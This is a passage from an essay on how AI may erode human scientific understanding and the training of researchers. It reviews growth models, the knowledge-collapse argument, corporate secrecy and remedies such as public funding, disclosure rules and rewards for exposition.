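Sahai (2026) gives a more direct reason in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, a guest essay on Terence Tao's blog. He imagines an AI system designing a one-terawatt fusion power plant, which would produce roughly a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. The design relies on principles no human had thought of, and robots are ready to build it. Nobody has operated anything like it, so people can't know from past experience how to contain a failure or where the stored energy would go in a shutdown.

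An AI system might prove that the plant is safe, but as Sahai points out, "a theorem can only exist within a model". A proof that the walls will hold might assume that radiation weakens the steel at a certain rate. Someone has to know that the proof depends on this rate, ask how well experiments have established it, and decide whether the remaining doubt is acceptable.

Sahai considers the reply that AI should settle those questions too, and then decide whether to build the plant. He calls this "a serious position", but says it would leave enormous decisions resting on reasons that no human community understands. He also considers the objection that AI will make each expert so productive that a few would be enough. He answers that understanding takes time, and that human biology limits how fast anyone can understand something. He wants societies to maintain a "deployable intellectual reserve"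 of mathematically trained people who can study important AI results outside their usual fields.

Sahai's argument is stronger about goals than about safety. He concedes that human involvement doesn't automatically improve a technical decision. If machines became reliably better than people at finding faults in power plants, a human committee might approve a bad plant or block a good one, and a second, independent AI system might be a better check. People would still need a way to find out whether both systems had the same blind spot, like the one that let an amateur beat a superhuman Go program. But technical skill can't determine how much risk a town should accept in return for cheap electricity. The townspeople can make that choice without understanding the plasma physics, but they need someone they trust to explain the risks and alternatives.

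This is a good case for paying people to understand inventions that could do great harm or change many people's lives, but a much weaker one for paying for a human explanation of every new glue. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) takes a broader view, describing a future in which AI helps sustain both the community of mathematicians and the role of understanding in "advancing and aligning" the uses of mathematics. In *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, Tao (2026) also points to a report by Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, which expects people to remain essential for choosing promising questions and judging whether AI's results are reliable.

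### Whether progress itself would slow

A loss of understanding would matter even to someone who cares only about new products if it eventually led to fewer of them. Narayanan and Kapoor made this case in *Could AI slow science?* in July 2025. They begin with what they call the production-progress paradox: the number of scientific papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but progress seems to have been steady at best. For example, researchers who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones.

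Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the flood of papers is partly to blame. Scientists can read only so much, so in a crowded field they rely on papers that are already famous and overlook unusual ideas. If so, AI that helps everyone write more papers will make the problem worse. They compare this to adding lanes to a motorway when traffic is queuing at a toll booth.

Smith attributes the slowdown mainly to the easy discoveries having already been made. This disagreement matters because more researchers of any kind will help if discoveries have become harder, but may not if scientists already produce more research than they can absorb. The second explanation depends on the readers being human. An AI system that reads every paper could notice a neglected one, although Narayanan and Kapoor think existing search tools such as Google Scholar have concentrated attention further.

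Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that accurate predictions will keep scientists using bad theories. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the planets' movements very well, because they added small extra circles, called epicycles, whenever the predictions went wrong. The theory that replaced theirs was simpler but no more accurate. A machine that was excellent at adding epicycles might have delayed the change. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an experiment by Vafa and colleagues, who trained an AI model on 10 million planetary orbits. The model became very good at predicting orbits without learning the law of gravity.

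That experiment is weak evidence about the AI systems of late 2026, which can explain their reasoning in words and have introduced new ideas into mathematics. In 2025, one reader had already objected that the essay answered predictions about future AI with evidence about existing models. The essay's historical example from mathematics is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on machines having any particular weakness.

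William Thurston, a topologist who thought the product of mathematics was understanding, began his career studying foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. He proved the field's most prominent theorems so quickly that people started advising students to avoid it, because he was "cleaning it out". Plenty of interesting questions remained, but he already had the credit for the famous ones, and newcomers found his papers hard to read. Within a few years most people had left the field. Thurston later thought that neighbouring fields would have progressed much faster if they had stayed.

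An AI system that solves the famous problems in a hundred fields could lead people to leave each of them, as Thurston's work did in his. Thurston moved on to other subjects, but an AI system can keep working on the questions that people abandoned. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument must therefore also assume that machines will lack something the departing people would have supplied. They accept that in weather forecasting and developing new materials, the result may matter more than anyone's understanding of it.

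### What growth models predict

Economists have begun to include AI in their models of how research produces growth. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, use a standard equation in which the new knowledge produced each year is

*ω* × *A* × *S*,

where *A* is the existing stock of knowledge, *S* is the number of scientists and *ω* is their productivity. They then split productivity into four stages:

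*ω* = *α* × *β* × *γ* × *δ*.

The four terms measure how good scientists are at choosing questions, having ideas, designing something to test, and testing it. Because the terms are multiplied together, a weakness at any stage slows the whole process. If knowledge grows by 2% a year and AI doubles productivity in design, growth rises to 4%. If scientists also become half as good at choosing questions, perhaps because fewer of them learned how, growth falls back to 2%.

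The equation does not distinguish between knowledge that people understand and knowledge that only machines can use. People affect growth through *S* and through their judgment, by which Agrawal and colleagues mean the ability to work out what matters and what might have caused it, especially where there is little data. They assume judgment will remain hard for AI for about ten years, though they don't rule out machines acquiring it. Their model therefore shows what would happen if growth needed human understanding, but not that it does.

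The economist Charles Jones argues that output is limited by "weak links", the tasks that improve most slowly. If a job has three equal steps and a machine does one of them instantly, the job still takes two thirds as long, so a worker can complete only 50% more jobs. Jones calculates that even unlimited automation of all thinking work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only about 50%. In his model with Christopher Tonetti, automation leaves output only 4% higher after 20 years than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher after 40. Davidson and colleagues, however, found that growth could accelerate without limit despite weak links if automation spread to new tasks fast enough.

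If Jones is right, technology spending might not quadruple for a long time, so a fall in the yield would reduce what people learn. If Davidson is right, growth in *T* could easily make up for a lower yield.

### Whether AI leads firms to bolder research

In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) ask what kind of research a firm would choose. They treat an invention as a combination of existing ideas. Ideas from distant fields are harder to combine, but success brings a larger advance and larger profits. Thomas Edison, for instance, got the idea of an electric lighting network by combining his light bulb with the pipe system that supplied gas lamps.

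AI makes distant combinations easier, which should encourage bold research. But it also helps rivals, so each invention earns money for a shorter time before a better one replaces it. A simple example shows how this can favor modest projects, although in the paper distant combinations are riskier rather than more expensive. Suppose a modest project costs 10 and earns 4 a year, while a bold one costs 30 and earns 8 a year. If a rival takes ten years to catch up, the modest project makes a profit of 30 and the bold one makes 50. If the rival takes four years, the modest project makes 6 and the bold one makes 2.

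In the model, firms may become bolder as AI takes over the first research tasks, then more cautious once it does a large share of them. Growth can still rise because small inventions arrive more often, but it can slow if firms become cautious quickly enough. Under some conditions, society would be better off if firms attempted more distant combinations than they choose to.

In Joshua Gans's models, by contrast, weak AI encourages scientists to stay in familiar areas, and only powerful AI leads them to explore. The two approaches give different predictions about what happens as AI improves because Bazzichi and colleagues focus on competition between inventors, while Gans focuses on how well AI can fill the gaps between things people already know. Neither approach has been tested against firms' behaviour in 2026. Hill and Stein (2026) provide some encouraging evidence from biology. After DeepMind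 released AlphaFold 2, basic research increased on proteins whose shapes had been unknown, relative to proteins whose shapes were already known.

Bold research also differs from basic research, because a firm can combine distant ideas and sell the result without ever finding out why the combination works.

### Knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) comes closest to formalizing the joint-product argument. Its model covers people who learn in order to make decisions, such as doctors and investors, rather than people in laboratories. A good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms. People acquire both through the same effort. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare fault in her own system also learns something that would help others, and she may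 post it on a website such as Stack Overflow. She does the work to fix her system, so the general knowledge is a byproduct.

AI that gives good specific advice reduces the reason to make that effort. Each person still decides well, because everyone can draw on the general knowledge that earlier people built up. But people add less to it, and what they have goes out of date as the world changes. If *X* measures how precise a community's general knowledge is and *L* is what people's learning adds, next year's value follows from

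1/*X*(next year) = 1/(*X* + *L*) + *V*,

where *V* measures how much the world has changed. With *X* = 2, *L* = 2 and *V* = 0.25, the right-hand side is 0.5, so *X* stays at 2. If people rely on AI and *L* falls to 0.5, *X* drops to about 1.5. General knowledge also makes effort worthwhile, since a doctor who doesn't understand the disease gains little from studying the patient. As *X* falls, people therefore learn even less, and in the worst case general knowledge disappears. The AI's advice then becomes useless too, because nobody can make sense of it.

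Knowledge can collapse completely only if people respond very strongly to the rewards of learning. In the model, the cost of effort *e* is *e*^*α*/*α*, and knowledge can fall to zero only if *α* is less than 1.25. This means that when the payoff from learning falls by 1%, people must cut their effort by more than about 4%. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured this response. If the response is weaker than that, people will still know less than before, but their knowledge will not fall to zero.

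The main version of the model also assumes that AI supplies no general knowledge of its own. That may suit a program that gives investment advice, but it poorly describes systems that have proved famous conjectures. Acemoglu and his co-authors relax the assumption in an extension where AI generates new data without human help, and some general knowledge then survives even if people stop learning. *Your LLM needs a grandmother* objects that each generation in the model makes its choices without older people alongside it. In real life, experienced people can teach the young, which might keep knowledge from collapsing.

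Some evidence supports the first step in the argument. Public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow fell by 25% as people took their questions to chatbots, according to *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. A programmer who asks a chatbot may learn as much as one who asks on Stack Overflow, but she leaves no public answer for others. In the joint-product model, this decline is a fall in *s*, the share of new knowledge that becomes public, and it does not prove that programmers have learned less.

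### Why laboratories may train fewer people

The danger to the training of scientists seems more immediate than a general collapse of knowledge. A doctoral student might cost a laboratory $40,000 a year and do work worth $50,000, so the laboratory gains by training her. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, employing her costs the laboratory $35,000 a year more than using AI. She would be just as valuable to the companies she later works for and the students she later teaches, but the laboratory never received that value.

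*The Industrialization of Research* compares researchers and computer hardware as investments. A researcher trained in her twenties may still be producing knowledge and teaching others thirty years later, while computer hardware becomes obsolete in three to five years. An institution that has just bought hardware is under pressure to use it intensively before it does, so it may hire fewer students. Results increase at first, and the shortage of people who can correct the machines appears only later.

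That delay could be very long. A field of 3,000 researchers with thirty-year careers would stay the same size if 100 people started and 100 retired each year. If it began to admit only 50 a year, it would still have 2,500 researchers after ten years, and few people outside it would notice a problem. After thirty years it would have 1,500. If it went back to admitting 100 a year after the first ten years, it would stay at 2,500 for another two decades, until the smaller groups admitted in those ten years began to retire.

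Companies face a similar choice when they decide whether to automate entry-level jobs. Acemoglu and his co-authors describe a 2025 model by Ide in which this automation can slow long-run growth because beginners no longer learn tacit knowledge from experts. Each firm has little reason to prevent this, since a beginner it trains can leave for a rival.

Students may also decide not to apply. In *What should we tell our students?*, Lozano-Robledo (2026) published a message from an undergraduate who had once wanted an academic career in mathematics and was now at a loss. He had received similar messages and warned that "students are making decisions now", but he advised students to carry on studying. Messages to one professor can't show how many students will leave, and admissions figures for 2027 will be much better evidence.

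AI could also make training cheaper. If an AI tutor helped students reach the frontier in four years instead of eight, the same budget could train twice as many. Training fewer people would be reasonable if science needed fewer, but laboratories will decide how many to train based on what students are worth to the laboratory, which was never governments' main reason for paying for their training.

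### A company that could use any discovery

AI could also weaken the first premise, that whoever pays for knowledge gets only part of its value. Nelson expected firms with many product lines to do more basic research, because they could use more of what they found. A company whose AI system could invent in any field would be the extreme case of such a firm.

In the earlier example, a basic discovery has three further applications across ten industries. Suppose each application is worth 4 to a firm that can use it, and the research costs 10. A firm active in two industries expects to gain 2.4 and a firm in five expects 6, so neither would pay for the research. The owner of a general inventing system could work in all ten and expects 12, so it would. Such a company might pay for a great deal of basic science that no narrower firm would fund.

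AI companies already pay for some research of this kind, including Anthropic's fundamental biology and OpenAI's pure mathematics. They also have other motives, such as training their models. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI companies mostly want headlines about discoveries to help them win favourable policies.

A company that can use a discovery everywhere may still not fund the research if rivals can use the discovery too. If three such companies shared the gains equally, each would expect 4 from the research, and none would pay for it. The company therefore needs to keep the discovery secret or have few competitors, and both leave everyone else worse off.

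If companies keep their findings secret, more research may not add to public knowledge. If the company spends 30 on basic research and publishes a tenth of what it learns, *K* rises by only 3. Universities might then spend their own money rediscovering what the company kept secret.

Market power affects who benefits from the products. Customers have received most of the gains from past innovation because rivals imitated it, and a company that nobody could imitate would keep more. It would also have less reason to invent products that replaced its own, as Arrow argued. But Bazzichi and colleagues' model suggests that such a company might choose bolder research, because it would have longer to profit from a success.

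Relying on a single source could also affect what people learn. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, models AI systems that gather people's beliefs and feed them back to the public. In the model, replacing several specialised systems with one global system makes people worse informed about at least one aspect of the world.

A publicly owned system could in principle use discoveries in every field without needing to hide them. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, is a step in that direction. It aims to double scientific productivity within ten years by connecting AI systems to the national laboratories. But *The Industrialization of Research* argues that national security and competition with China shape the mission's priorities. Governments also have reasons for secrecy, as the wartime patent orders showed.

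### Which remedy repairs which premise

Each of the usual proposals addresses a different part of the argument.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct public funding | People pay mainly for products | Raises *D* |
| Public computing and instruments | Outsiders can't study or test what machines invent | Gets more knowledge from *D* |
| Conditions on disclosure or explanation | Machines invent without teaching anyone | Raises *y* |
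| Payment for exposition | Scientists earn little by explaining a known result | Raises *D*, and directs it to understanding |
| Rewards after the fact | Whoever produces knowledge gets little of its value | Gives producers a larger share |

Direct funding is the simplest remedy. In the hypothetical country, doubling the science budget from 15 to 30 makes up for the whole fall in the yield. But it is hard to know when to do this, because nobody measures *y*. A government that waited until productivity slowed would be responding a decade or more after the problem began.

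The funding needed depends on how much people have to understand. Sahai proposes that research groups spend a term or a year studying a single set of ideas from an AI system. A group of five people might cost $1 million a year, so a country could have 100 groups for $100 million, less than 0.1% of what the United States spends on basic research. That would be enough to study the most consequential inventions, but not thousands of proofs and proteins, and it would not replace the students that laboratories no longer hired.

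*Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* recommends spending the money on equipment instead. It argues that AI has made hypotheses easy to produce, so the means of testing them, such as powerful microscopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers, are now scarce. No single university or company uses such equipment enough to justify its cost, and governments can fund it without guessing which hypothesis will turn out to be right. China has more than 90 very large facilities under construction.

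Equipment would relieve the bottleneck that Tomašev and colleagues describe, but it does not guarantee that anyone learns why a result holds. An automated laboratory can confirm 10,000 machine-made hypotheses without a person understanding any of them. Tomašev and colleagues also disagree with Sahai in doubting that more PhDs are the way to better science. Equipment helps most if the goal is more verified results, while adding people helps most if the goal is understanding.

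Public computing may counteract the narrowing of research topics that Hao and colleagues associated with AI. The essay cites a study by Boudou and McKeon, who found that researchers moved to newer and less popular topics when they got more public computing. But computing time alone won't let a university explain a company's discovery if the company doesn't give outsiders access to the model that made it.

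### Making inventors disclose more

Governments could also require inventors to share more of what they learn in return for patents, approval or public contracts. If this raised the yield from 0.05 to 0.08 units of knowledge per unit of spending, technology spending of 100 would contribute 8 units of knowledge instead of 5. Companies would face higher costs and might invent less, but spending could fall to 62.5 before the gain in knowledge disappeared. People would lose some products, though, and many would reasonably prefer those products to the extra knowledge.

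Regulators would do better to ask companies for things they can check, such as the data, the failed attempts and access to the model for outside scientists, than to require a correct explanation for every invention. Such a requirement would have kept aspirin off the market for most of the twentieth century. It would also encourage companies to submit explanations that merely sound convincing, which AI can write in any quantity. Anthropic's release of its failed protein designs shows that a company can share checkable material without revealing everything. Tomašev and colleagues suggest markets for scientific data that would also put a price on negative results, giving companies some reason to sell them instead of hiding them.

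A company can avoid conditions attached to patents by keeping the invention secret. Conditions on drug approval or public contracts are harder to escape, because the company can't sell the product without meeting them.

Acemoglu and his co-authors consider the much more drastic remedy of making AI's advice less accurate so that people keep learning. According to the MIT Stone Center, the policy would begin with a temporary moratorium on AI agents and end with a permanent cap on their accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this politically infeasible. It would also be hard to defend in medicine, where patients would suffer from deliberately worse predictions. A gentler option in the same model is to improve how people share what they learn, which always makes society better off and a collapse less likely. This is a reason to prefer disclosure rules to limits on accuracy.

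Funders can also change the tools. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that people usually judge an AI research tool by whether it saves time, and rarely by how it affects the user's understanding or the field as a whole. A funder could run a trial in which half the chemists use the tool, then test all of them without it. The trial would cost little compared with building the tool, and it would give governments a first rough measure of whether people were still learning from technology.

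### Paying people to explain

Even when an answer is fully disclosed, somebody has to turn it into something others can use. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes that universities give what he calls motivated explanations as much academic credit as they have given proofs. A proof begins with definitions and shows that a theorem follows, whereas a motivated explanation introduces a definition only when the reader can see what problem it solves. It may start with a natural idea that turns out to be wrong, and it should also show why anyone would want the theorem. Sanderson makes popular videos about mathematics, but he is not asking for more popularisation, and some of these explanations would make sense only to experts.

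Timothy Gowers spent roughly half his working time for about five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, which contains many explanations of this kind. He has said that he probably wouldn't have been offered the job without his Fields Medal. Sanderson thinks it's a shame that a mathematician should need the subject's highest prize before feeling free to explain mathematics.

Sanderson admits that no program will ever check a motivated explanation as Lean checks a proof. But a hiring committee can still judge whether an explanation makes clear where each new idea came from. Litt raised a more serious difficulty, which is that AI can write explanations too. A university that counted explanations would soon receive thousands, and would be no better at finding the people who understood the ideas. It could instead fund teaching directly, through seminars and workshops where people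 have to answer questions about the ideas.

Rewarding research after the fact avoids some of this guesswork. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people can recognise real progress only in retrospect, long after a university has had to decide whom to hire. A foundation could promise in 2026 to pay, in 2036, for the explanations that other researchers had found most useful. It would not have to predict which results would deserve attention, and researchers would have a reason to write for readers.

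Such prizes arrive too late to pay for the work, but investors could pay for it in advance in return for a share of any prize. If an explanation costs 10 to produce and has a one in ten chance of winning 150, it brings in 15 on average. Few researchers could afford nine failures, but a backer who paid for a hundred such projects would probably make a profit. The foundation would then pay about 1,500 for work that cost 1,000. That is 50% more than a government would spend funding the same projects with grants, but the foundation would pay only for explanations that had proved useful.

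The judges would still have to decide what counts as use. Machines could produce citations too, so it would be better to look for people who had used an idea from the explanation to solve a new problem. This test would also have a limitation, because by 2036 a machine may have solved the problem before a person could.
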